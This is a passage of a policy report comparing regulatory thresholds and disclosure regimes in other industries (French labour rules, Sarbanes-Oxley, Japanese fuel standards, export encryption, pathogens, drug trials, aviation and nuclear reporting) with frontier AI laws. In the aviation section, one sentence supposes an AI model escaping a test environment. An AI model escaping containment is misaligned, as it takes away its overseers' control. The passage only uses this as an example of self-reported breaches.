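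Researchers would need to find developers that had enough money, chips and staff but still gave up frontier training as they approached a threshold before they could attribute concentration to frontier rules. Chinese companies are a poor test because export controls also affect them. Mid-sized American and European developers would be a better test, particularly any that stop just below $500 million in revenue or 10^25 operations.

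## Statistical studies of thresholds and compliance costs in other industries

Too few AI companies are near a legal threshold for anyone to know whether companies commonly stop just below one, but other industries have had such thresholds for decades. Studies of French employers, small American listed companies and Japanese carmakers show how businesses adjust to a threshold. Studies of web technology and genetically modified crops examine the cost of compliance and whether it favours large companies.

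### How economists measure bunching

Bunching is a pile-up of firms on the favourable side of a threshold. To measure it, economists sort firms by size into narrow bands and count the firms in each. They fit a smooth curve to the counts in bands well away from the threshold and use it to estimate how many firms would be near the threshold without the law. They then compare that estimate with the actual count.

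Suppose a duty begins when a company's revenue reaches $100 million. These figures are invented:

| Revenue | Firms expected from the curve | Firms observed |
|---|---|---|
| $97–98 million | 42 | 42 |
| $98–99 million | 41 | 47 |
| $99–100 million | 40 | 64 |
| $100–101 million | 39 | 18 |
| $101–102 million | 38 | 29 |
| $102–103 million | 37 | 37 |

There are 30 more firms than expected just below the threshold and 30 fewer just above it. Dividing 30 by the 40 firms expected in a typical band gives a bunching ratio of 0.75. The excess is the same size as if every firm up to $0.75 million over the threshold had moved below it. In practice, some firms much further above the threshold will move below it, and some just above it will stay where they are.

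The method assumes that a threshold doesn't affect firms far from it, which is not always true. Until 2009, Finnish firms with more than €50,500 of annual capital depreciation paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms just below that amount. The number of firms above the threshold was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. The shortfall extended to firms with more than eight times the threshold amount, so a study of only the firms near the threshold would have missed most of it.

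### French firms that report 49 employees

French companies take on many new duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council to represent staff, with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. They also need a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these duties from tax records for 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers.

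A graph of the number of firms against their size, with both on logarithmic scales, is normally close to a straight line sloping downward. In the French tax records the line breaks at 50 employees, with more firms than expected at 49 employees and fewer than expected between 50 and about 58. Beyond that, the line continues at the same slope but a lower level. Garicano and colleagues took this lower level as evidence that the duties make each worker more expensive, so that larger firms hire fewer people. They estimated that the cost of the duties was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

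They also found a fixed saving worth about 94% of one worker's annual wage, perhaps because firms that have to collect more information about their staff become better organised. For a firm with 50 employees, the total burden is therefore 50 × 0.023 − 0.941, or about a fifth of one annual wage, which is roughly €6,700 at the average wage in the study. The burden rises with each additional worker.

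Some firms seemed to stop growing to avoid this cost. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4% of those with 47. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These estimates depend heavily on the economic model. When Garicano and colleagues varied their assumption about how quickly a firm's returns diminish as it grows, the equivalent tax ranged from 0.7% to 5.9%.

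A later study casts doubt on whether these firms were small. Employers report the headcounts in the tax records themselves. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated the headcounts from payroll records, which list every employee and are much harder to falsify, and found that the cluster of firms at 49 employees disappeared.

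The share of firms that under-reported their workforce jumped from about 50% to 70% as their true size reached 50. Under-reporting by one employee suddenly became more common among firms with 50 employees, under-reporting by two among firms with 51, and so on, each giving a reported size of 49. Honest mistakes would not produce that pattern. The duties also depended on the reported number. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% when the reported workforce passed 49, but hardly changed when the true workforce passed 49.

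Garicano and colleagues considered whether firms misreport their headcounts and thought it unlikely to matter much. France threatens employers who lie to the authorities with large fines and prison, and in 2009 it had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Hours and investment per worker also rise just below the threshold, as they would if firms really were avoiding new hires. But according to Askenazy and colleagues, a false headcount on the tax form carries no tax penalty, and labour inspectors have no use for the number.

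In the payroll data, Garicano and colleagues saw a weaker jump at 50, while Askenazy and colleagues saw none. The pile-up is probably mostly false reporting. The 2.3% estimate still partly holds, because it comes mainly from the line's lower position above the threshold. But it assumes that the larger firms obey the law, and many of them had no works council.

In the terms used for AI developers, these firms practised concealment as well as threshold avoidance. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms that under-reported kept growing about as fast as similar firms that did not.

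The threshold may also affect what firms invent. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that when export markets grew, firms just below 50 employees increased their innovation much less than other firms. They estimated that the duties reduce French innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The reduction was limited to incremental inventions, because a firm that was going to cross the threshold anyway had reason to attempt an invention big enough to take it well past 50 employees. Askenazy and colleagues advise caution about this work too, since it assumes that firms comply.

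### American companies below $75 million

The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 requires a listed company's managers to assess its internal financial controls and an outside auditor to check their assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with a public float (the market value of shares not held by directors and other insiders) below $75 million.

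Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, asked whether some companies stayed small to keep the exemption. They compared exempt companies with already covered companies that had a market value of no more than $150 million. The covered companies had little reason to care about the $75 million threshold, because for most of the period they could leave the stricter category only if their revenue and float both fell below $25 million for two years. Gao and colleagues made the same comparison for 1999 to 2001, before the law, to subtract any difference that already existed.

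In a 2008 draft covering 6,946 annual observations, Gao and colleagues found that the law made exempt companies 8.5 percentage points more likely to have a float below $75 million a year later. These companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the quarter that ended on the day the float was measured. It is unclear whether managers did this to save their shareholders money or because they disliked the closer scrutiny.

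The pile-up was modest. In *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, Dharmapala (2023) collected the public float of a much larger group of companies from their annual filings for 1993 to 2015. There was no bunching before the law. Afterwards, there were 1,272 observations between $66 million and $75 million, 151 more than the 1,121 expected from the curve. That is an excess of about 13%, or roughly 12 companies a year. The bunching ratio was 1.2, as if companies were willing to give up at most $1.2 million of float to stay exempt.

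Nearly all of this happened before 2010. Bunching then almost vanished, even though Congress made the exemption permanent that year and companies could still gain by staying below the threshold. Compliance may have become cheaper. Gao and colleagues mention that a shortage of auditors who understood the new rules pushed up fees in the early years.

Dharmapala warns that a small pile-up below the threshold could mean either that the law is cheap to obey or that avoiding it is expensive. Earlier accounting research suggests that companies can manage their float without prohibitive cost, so he doubts that the burden was as large as critics said.

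Audit fees give a more direct measure of cost. According to RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, the typical company worth less than $75 million paid 1.14% of its 2004 revenue in audit fees if it filed an internal-control report and 0.79% if it did not. For companies worth more than $1 billion, the figures were 0.13% and 0.07%. Relative to revenue, the gap between filers and non-filers was about six times as large for the smallest companies. These figures leave out staff time, and filers may have differed from non-filers in other ways.

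### Japanese cars that gained weight

In Japan, a car's fuel-economy target falls in steps as its weight rises, so a slightly heavier car can qualify for a noticeably easier target. Suppose a car weighing 1,190 kilograms has to travel 18 kilometres on a litre of fuel, while one weighing 1,200 kilograms has to travel only 16. A manufacturer whose 1,190-kilogram car manages 16.5 kilometres can meet the target either by improving the engine or by adding 10 kilograms to the car.

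*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) found that manufacturers did add weight. Cars clustered at the weights where the target drops. The data cover ten years of the Japanese market and two changes in the rules, according to a summary by E2e, a group that studies energy efficiency. The government also introduced a subsidy during this period for cars that beat their targets, so Ito and Sallee could compare models from 2008 with those from 2012 to see how manufacturers changed both weight and fuel economy.

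In an early draft, Ito and Sallee estimated that 10% of vehicles were at these steps. They estimated that the added weight caused $1,500 of harm per affected car, partly because heavier cars are more dangerous to other people in a crash. The total was $700 million a year, which implies about 470,000 affected cars a year. The cost figures depend on how much harm each extra kilogram does, so they are less certain than the clustering.

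This is the closest of these cases to a rule based on training compute. Regulators wanted cars that used less fuel, but they tied the standard to weight, which manufacturers could change more cheaply than fuel use. Training compute is a similar stand-in for dangerous capability. A developer that trimmed a training run and ran the finished model for longer on each question would be acting much like the carmakers. The added weight worked against the aim of the law because heavier cars burn more fuel, whereas a smaller training run does no harm in itself. The risk is that an equally capable model would receive less oversight.

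A carmaker also has more decisions to make, because it can adjust every model in its range and each adjustment earns an easier target. Under the American state laws, a developer that is already covered saves much less by scaling down a model. The European AI Act attaches more of its duties to individual models, so it is closer to the Japanese rule, but its threshold is so low that a leading developer would have to cut its training a great deal to get below it.

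### Do compliance costs favour large companies?

The European Union began enforcing its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in May 2018. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used, for example to place advertisements or measure their audience. The published version reports that websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors fell by 15% in the week after enforcement began, while concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%.

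Concentration can rise even when the largest supplier loses customers. Suppose one supplier works for 1,000 websites and ten small ones work for 100 each. If the large supplier drops to 950 websites and each small one drops to 75, total use falls by 15%, but the largest supplier's share rises from 50% to 56%. Something similar happened in Europe, where websites were more likely to keep their largest suppliers. The increase in concentration came mainly from suppliers that handle personal data, and the relative shares of companies owned by Facebook and Google grew.

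Johnson and colleagues found that supplier use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. The initial change may have come from websites' choices rather than the law's direct costs to suppliers, since a website owner worried about liability has reason to choose a well-known supplier. A bank or hospital choosing an AI model might do the same, which would favour the leading developers even if compliance cost their rivals very little.

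Genetically modified crops are a harder test, because a company cannot sell them until regulators accept them. Critics had long called the approval process slow and expensive, but nobody had properly measured its private and social costs when Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford (2006) published their first findings in *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops*. Their 2007 study found that total costs varied widely between developers. One reason was that developers expected to need different numbers of field trials and laboratory tests to satisfy each country's regulator, according to *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops* (2007), a summary from ISAAA, which promotes these crops.

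Vague requirements could favour large companies, because a company that has won approval before has a better idea of what is enough, and a company with plenty of money can afford to do more than is needed. But the study measured costs, not market shares, so it can't show whether smaller companies gave up. Subramaniam and Reed followed crop approvals over about 25 years and argue that rising costs and risks forced the industry to change. They include the costs of developing and marketing a crop as well as getting it approved, so it's hard to say how much was due to regulation.

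Delay can matter more than fees. In the Philippines, the direct costs of getting genetically modified crops approved were about the same as the research costs or lower, but the benefits lost through even a fairly short delay were greater than either. The release calculation for a large AI developer gave a similar result.

### How much carries over to AI

A count of AI models could miss avoidance on the scale that Dharmapala found in the United States, because so few firms develop such models. If an AI threshold caused the same 13% excess, researchers would need a band where they expected about 220 models to distinguish it from chance by the usual margin of two standard deviations. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is for only 81 models of any size above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

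AI developers may also spend less time near a threshold than French firms do. In France, only 0.32% of firms with fewer than 50 employees crossed the threshold in an average year, so a manager could plan around it for a long time. The gap in the French tax data extends to about 18% above the threshold. If the same proportion applied to training compute, developers would cut only runs they had planned at between 1.0 and 1.18 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer whose largest run grew fourfold each year would pass through that range in about six weeks. It would have little reason to keep a run below the threshold if the next one would cross it anyway.

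This argument is weaker if better algorithms allow some developers to stay near the threshold for years. The $500 million revenue threshold could also matter for longer, but it would be harder to manipulate than public float. An American company only had to depress its share price on one day of the year, whereas an AI company would have to turn away customers to stay below the revenue threshold.

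If the French results on innovation apply to AI, a threshold would discourage a cautious company from training a slightly larger model much more than it would discourage a leader from attempting a big advance. That is a reason to look for threshold avoidance among the followers. The analogy is loose, because Aghion and colleagues measured patents across many kinds of French businesses.

Measured costs also suggest that most AI developers would have little to gain. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the audit-fee difference would be $300,000 at the rate for large American companies (0.06% of revenue) and $1.75 million at the rate for the smallest companies (0.35%). Gao and colleagues cite much higher industry estimates for the cost of Section 404, about 0.5% of revenue for multibillion-dollar companies and close to 3% for small ones. At 3%, the same developer would pay $15 million.

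All of these costs are well below the $50 million assumed in the release calculation. With a cost of $1.75 million and five months of sales, the rule's paperwork would change the decision only for a developer that expected to gain less than $350,000 a month from release, compared with $10 million a month under the original assumption. At a cost of $15 million, the threshold would be $3 million a month. Financial audits and AI safety work are very different, so these estimates give only a sense of scale, and they leave out the cost of any delay.

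Early studies of the AI laws could overstate their lasting effect. Bunching in the United States mostly disappeared after seven years, and most of the change in web technology was over within one year. Companies may react strongly in 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws are new, and much less once they know what compliance involves. Even a temporary reaction could matter in AI, because a developer can gain a generation of models in a year.

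Payroll records revealed the under-reporting in the French case because they held a second count of the same employees, which employers had strong reasons to get right. Reported training compute has no such check at present. Regulators could compare it with chip-rental bills, electricity use or the accounts a developer gives its investors. A company that understated its compute would then have to falsify several sets of records, including some that belong to other companies.

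The evidence on concentration applies more to universal rules than to frontier-specific ones. The GDPR covers small companies as well as large ones, and small and large seed companies both need approval for a new crop. Both cases therefore support exempting small AI developers. They are more worrying for the EU AI Act because it has no revenue test.

None of these studies measures withholding. A French firm that avoids hiring a fiftieth worker also goes without that worker's labor. The Japanese manufacturers sold their heavier cars to the public, and a seed company earns little from a crop it cannot sell. An unreleased AI model, however, can do valuable work for its developer, so a threshold that caused hardly any withholding among carmakers might cause much more among AI companies.

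The nearest equivalent to withholding a model is taking a listed company private, since the new owners escape the disclosure rules but keep the business. Using figures from earlier research, Dharmapala calculates that private buyers acquired 110 small American companies in the 29 months after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, compared with 86 in the 31 months before it. This suggests the Act may have prompted some buyouts, but the numbers are small and buyers had many other reasons to act. To measure withholding in AI, researchers would need to know when developers finished and released each model, for models on both sides of a threshold. Developers always announce the release date but seldom say when they finished the model.

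## Case histories of secrecy in other regulated technologies

Case histories can sometimes show why firms held back, whereas counting firms on either side of a threshold usually shows only how many did. A few of the cases involve technologies that were useful to their owners before anyone else had them. Most of the rules described here applied to every exporter, laboratory, drug maker or airline, not only the most advanced. The cases are therefore evidence about the effect of having a rule, but much weaker evidence about the effect of exempting smaller competitors.

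### Encryption that companies weakened for export

In the early 1990s the US government classed most encryption software as a munition. Companies could sell any encryption at home, but they normally needed a State Department licence to export a product that kept messages secret. Officials could take as long as they wanted to decide, and could refuse on very general grounds. Mass-market software escaped most of these controls if its keys were only 40 bits long.

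A key is the secret number that unlocks an encrypted message, and a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke one in eight days with a single $83,000 computer. Testing every key would have taken that machine 15 days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key takes about 3 × 10^26 times as much work to find this way. The Council's committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit export limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

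Some companies made two versions of a product, and others weakened the only version they had. Netscape sold a boxed web browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and Canada. People abroad could also get its downloadable version, so Netscape limited that version to encryption it could easily export. The download was much more convenient, and far more Americans used it than the boxed version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module, which American customers could replace but often wouldn't.

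Writing separate versions of a product for domestic and foreign customers was fairly cheap, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting a second version cost much more. Foreign customers accounted for about half of American vendors' sales, so the export rules also weakened products sold in the United States, where the rules did not apply. Uncertainty about the rules made this worse. One company removed all the cryptography from a product, including functions for checking users' identity that the rules exempted.

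Netscape's two browsers are unusually good evidence that a rule caused a company to withhold something. Netscape offered two versions of the same product at the same time, and the strength of each version's encryption depended on whether foreigners could get it. Safety worries or scarce computing power would not explain that difference. No AI developer has yet produced such a clear comparison.

The companies withheld strong encryption from foreign customers, but they were hardly hoarding it, because they sold it to anyone at home who wanted it. The licensing system did allow something closer to an internal-public gap. According to the National Research Council, the government generally let American-controlled firms use stronger encryption in their own offices abroad, and made a similar allowance for banks. A multinational could then protect its own messages with encryption that it could not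 readily sell to other companies in the same country.

The committee thought the controls had slowed the spread of encryption around the world, but it was cautious about how much, because few people in the United States used encryption either. Major foreign powers had their own encryption, which American export rules could not affect. Companies could also get round the controls legally. For example, an American company could sell a product's source code without encryption to a foreign company, which would add the encryption and resell the product.

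The government lifted most of the export restrictions in 2000, but the weakened encryption remained in use. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports a March 2015 scan of 539,000 secure sites among the world's million most popular web domains. Of these, 8.4%, or about 45,000, still accepted a form of key exchange designed to meet the old export rules. Modern browsers never asked for it, but an attacker between a browser and a website could alter their opening messages so that the site used the weak method and the browser accepted the result.

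The attack, called Logjam, relied on two prime numbers that nearly all these sites shared. After a week of calculation for each prime, the researchers could work out the secret for a single connection in about 70 seconds. Browser makers responded by rejecting such weak keys. Threatpost links Logjam with FREAK and DROWN, two attacks from the same period that also exploited leftover export-grade encryption.

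Current frontier AI laws do not limit how capable a product can be, so they give developers much less reason to weaken what they sell. A developer might still trim a model to stay below a compute threshold. The encryption case suggests that it might then sell the trimmed model everywhere, even where no threshold applies, to avoid maintaining two versions.

### Laboratories that gave up their pathogens

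In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by post. No American law prohibited this. Congress passed one the next year, and from 1997 anyone who shipped or received certain dangerous pathogens had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A laboratory that already had one of these pathogens and never sent it to anyone did not have to register.

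In 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to several American addresses, and five people died. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held anthrax. Morse (2015) explains in *Pathogen Security* that the CDC's list was probably incomplete because it covered only laboratories that had transferred or received the bacterium since 1997. An AI rule that applies only when a model is released leaves the same gap, because it doesn't cover models that developers keep in-house.

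Congress closed the gap with laws passed in 2001 and 2002 that regulated possession. A laboratory that held a listed pathogen had to register it, improve security and submit staff to background checks. Critics predicted that scientists would leave the field and that a few large institutions would come to control it.

Dias and colleagues, whose 2010 study Morse summarises, tested these predictions against published research on anthrax and Ebola. They found that the number of papers published each year rose after the laws took effect. More new authors entered the field than before, though many did not stay. Research also spread across more institutions. There was no mass departure of American scientists, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), and the US Army collaborated with others more than before.

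The research became much more expensive, however. The table gives the average number of papers per million dollars of American research funding.

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, not covered by the laws | 26 | 17 | 35% |

The third organism shows that research was becoming more expensive anyway. If the other two had followed the same trend, anthrax research would have produced about 11 papers per million dollars and Ebola research about nine. Compared with that trend, each anthrax paper cost about 3.7 times as much and each Ebola paper about 1.5 times as much, somewhat less than the two- to fivefold increase that Dias and colleagues reported.

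Even the lower figures may overstate the effect of the laws. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) notes that the team acknowledged it could not match funding to particular papers. Morse adds that the study didn't consider the kind of research involved or the rising cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. The government also greatly increased funding after 2001, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may spend some of it less productively. The growth in papers is hard to interpret too, because the added funding could have hidden a good deal of discouragement caused by the laws.

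Some laboratories responded to the select agent rules by destroying their microbial collections. *Destruction of Microbial Collections in Response to Select Agent and Toxin List* (Casadevall and Imperiale, 2010) reports at least 13 cases confirmed by questionnaire. The plant pathologist Anne Vidaver describes one such decision in KUNC's *Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists* (2011). She had spent a few years studying a bacterium that makes grass poisonous to sheep when the government added it to the select agent list. She could not raise the money for the new security measures, so she destroyed her cultures. A government laboratory had duplicates, but she knew of colleagues who had destroyed unique samples.

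The CDC told NPR that it helped scientists transfer pathogens to registered laboratories and in many cases helped pay for shipping. Casadevall replied that transfers took more effort than busy researchers could spare. A hospital that finds a listed pathogen in a patient, for instance, has only a few days to send it to a collection or destroy it.

Nobody knows how often collections were destroyed. Imperiale said the survey could not show this and might have missed many cases. Morse points out that some collections would have disappeared anyway for lack of steady funding. Morse co-chaired the committee that designed the original rule, and Casadevall is one of its prominent critics, so each had a position to defend.

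These laboratories gave up a capability instead of hoarding it. In the release calculation for AI, a small developer likewise did better to abandon its project when duties began at training. But Vidaver earned nothing from her cultures, and an AI company would be much less likely to delete an unreleased model that is speeding up its research.

The surveys also gave researchers no good way to count scientists who kept listed pathogens without registering them, since those scientists would have had to admit to a crime. Researchers could count the scientists who gave up their collections, because that was legal.

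### Drug trials that only the regulator saw

A drug company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every trial it intends to use to support its application. It has to describe its methods in advance and hand over the raw data afterwards. Until 2007, no federal law required companies to publish the results.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals published. The reviews covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

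| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, but the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. Publication also inflated the drugs' average effect by about a third, from 0.31 standard deviations in the full FDA data to 0.41 in the journals.

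Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unfavourable results or journals had rejected them. If companies were mainly responsible, they had a commercial reason, since a drug that seems to work better sells better. The approval rule did not cause this secrecy, and without it there might have been no complete record to compare with the journals.

The FDA had all the information, but the public still got a misleading picture. This is a problem for proposals that rely on confidential reports about internal AI models. Turner's team could check the journals because colleagues had obtained some of the FDA reviews through freedom of information requests. New York and Illinois exempt companies' summaries of internal AI use from such requests, so outside researchers could not do a similar check there.

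The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made companies disclose more about their clinical trials. They must register a covered trial on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results within 12 months of the trial's main completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. Early registration matters because the company has to announce the trial before it knows the result. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to register a capability test before running it.

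The requirement to report results at first applied only to products that the FDA had approved, so a company that abandoned a drug did not have to report its results. A 2016 rule extended the requirement to unapproved products, although a company still seeking approval can ask for more time. Legislators had begun with something like a release-triggered duty, and it took almost a decade to cover unreleased products. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the law still leaves out phase 1 drug trials, which are the earliest, along with observational studies and small feasibility studies of medical devices.

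Compliance has been patchy. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report under the new rule. Researchers had reported results on time for 41% of them and at any point for 64%. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, the government could not enforce the requirement with fines until the 2016 rule and was very slow to use them afterwards.

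*Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier research in which some investigators left finished trials marked as "ongoing" indefinitely to avoid disclosing the results while appearing to comply with disclosure rules. An AI developer could similarly avoid disclosure by continuing to call a model experimental.

Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy between the journal article and the ClinicalTrials.gov record in 74% of the large trials they examined from leading journals. That figure counts any mismatch, including small ones that might not mislead anybody. But researchers could find the discrepancies only because the law had created a second public account of each trial.

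The law probably increased disclosure. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials that supported FDA approval of high-risk cardiovascular devices* found more registration, reporting and journal publication after the law than before it. The study's design could not rule out other causes, such as medical journals' own refusal to publish unregistered trials.

### The terms on which pilots and nuclear operators report

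In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works on these terms:

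- NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report.
- The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes.
- A person who reports within ten days will normally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the breach in another way.
- That protection covers only inadvertent breaches, and only people with no recorded violation in the previous five years.

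Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent in more than two million reports. People will therefore disclose mistakes under these terms, but it is impossible to tell from the number of reports what share of mistakes they disclose. Pilots have much more to gain from reporting an error when they know a controller saw it than when nobody noticed.

A separate FAA programme offers airlines similar terms. An airline usually avoids a civil penalty if it reports its own inadvertent breach before the agency finds out, stops the breach at once and agrees on a lasting fix. These terms would suit an AI developer whose model escaped a test environment, but not a company that deliberately kept a model secret.

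Nuclear regulators rely less on operators coming forward. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Most operating sites have at least two resident inspectors. The operator must give them an office and immediate access to the plant, and they can watch routine work without an appointment. The commission publishes their findings and moves them to another site after several years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. Evaluators based inside AI companies would do a similar job.

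The nuclear power industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. About every two years, the institute sends a team, including staff from other companies' plants, to review each site. It keeps the detailed reports confidential but shares grades among the industry's chief executives, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account. Executives who would ignore a government warning may still act on a poor grade because their competitors hear about it at a meeting they attend.

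This confidentiality has some legal protection. A public interest group tried to obtain safety reports that the institute had voluntarily given to the commission. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could keep them confidential, partly because companies might otherwise stop supplying them.

Peer review did not stop operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania from sleeping in the control room. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in 1987 after learning about it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had privately criticised the plant's management for years, but people living nearby had no way of knowing that. After the shutdown, the institute sent a scathing assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

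Nuclear operators also had less to lose by being frank, because in 1979 most were regional monopolies and could explain their best methods to one another without helping a competitor. Airlines compete, but reports of near misses rarely reveal commercial secrets. A report on what an unreleased AI model can do may be one of the most valuable things a competitor could read, so AI developers would probably need much stronger guarantees of confidentiality than pilots or power companies did.

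### Whether an internal AI model resembles a secret process

An unapproved drug earns its owner almost nothing, so a company with a good drug wants approval, however tedious the process. An AI developer, however, can use an unreleased model internally right away. In the release calculation, one developer's internal uses for its computing power were so valuable that releasing the model was worth only $9 million a month, and a rule triggered by release was enough to prevent the release. If the model had been as useless internally as an unapproved drug, release would have been worth $300 million a month, and only a compliance cost above $1.5 billion would have prevented it.

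Drug companies are therefore a poor guide to whether AI developers will withhold models, though a reasonable one to how they might report test results. Manufacturing processes may be a better guide to withholding, because a company can earn money from a process, such as a recipe for a catalyst, for decades without selling it.

In a 1994 survey, later published as *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh asked 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing how they protected their inventions. The table shows the average share of inventions for which the laboratories considered each method effective.

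| Method | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Being first | 53% | 38% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

In these figures, secrecy was about equally effective for products and processes, which does not quite support the common claim that firms keep processes secret more than products. But patents and being first were much less effective for processes, which left secrecy as the best protection available for them. The survey is also more than 30 years old and covers manufacturers, not software companies.

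Secrecy suits processes because outsiders can't easily see them. In *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, Ganglmair and Reimers (2024) studied patenting as American states strengthened their trade secrets laws at different times. Patents on processes fell by more than patents on products. Because a patent has to describe the invention, companies were disclosing less about the inventions that others were least likely to discover for themselves. This is better evidence than the survey that a change in the law can make companies more secretive, although those laws rewarded secrecy, whereas frontier AI laws penalise disclosure mostly by accident.

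A coding model that a company uses to build its next model closely resembles a manufacturing process. Customers buy the finished model and cannot tell which internal model helped to make it. A company could keep the coding model to itself while selling excellent products, just as a chemical company sells the chemical and keeps the catalyst secret. The gap between its internal and public capabilities would then depend partly on how many generations of internal tools it kept back.

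The comparison with manufacturing has limits. Few members of the public would buy a catalyst recipe, but many would pay for a better coding model, so an AI company gives up far more revenue by keeping its model private than a manufacturer does by keeping a process secret. A manufacturing process also usually makes one kind of product, while a general-purpose model can help with research, sales and almost anything else the company does. That makes the model more valuable both to use in-house and to sell, and the comparison doesn't show which value rises faster.

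Governments sometimes order secrecy themselves. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, and it lifted most of the orders together when the war ended. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2019) found that the affected companies shifted their patenting into other fields until at least 1960. Patent records cannot show whether the companies changed what they invented or continued in the same fields without disclosing their work. The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but also to have made it harder for others to build on. If officials often ask AI companies to restrict findings, as they reportedly did with cryptography in 2026, the companies' publishing habits could stay changed long after the requests end.

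### Value, visibility and punishment

The cases differ in whether the technology was useful before its release, whether the regulator could see it, and what happened to people who disclosed it.

| Case | Value without release | What the regulator could see | Effect of disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Some, as firms could use strong encryption themselves | Products submitted for export | Possible delay or refusal |
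| Pathogens, 1997 to 2001 | Useful for research | Only laboratories that sent or received them | New duties |
| Pathogens after 2001 | Useful for research | Every registered holder | Costly duties and some risk of prosecution |
| Drug trials | Almost none | Every trial supporting an application | Lower sales if results were poor |
| Aviation mistakes | None | Mostly what people reported | Protection from most penalties |
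| Nuclear plants | Not applicable, since plants sell power as they run | Nearly everything on site | Confidential peer review, but public inspection findings |
| Internal AI models under state law | High for research | Companies' own summaries | Some confidentiality, but no immunity |

Internal AI models are most like pathogens before 2001, because a laboratory could make full use of a culture the government did not know about. The main difference is that New York's law makes large AI developers register, so a regulator there will know which companies to ask, even if it doesn't know exactly what they have.

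Regulators dealt with poor visibility by requiring registration earlier. Laboratories had to register what they possessed, and drug companies had to register trials at the start. Both changes produced much better records than the rules they replaced, but people could still avoid them, for example by destroying a culture or never declaring a trial finished. An AI developer would have less reason to destroy a model, but it would lose nothing by never declaring one finished.

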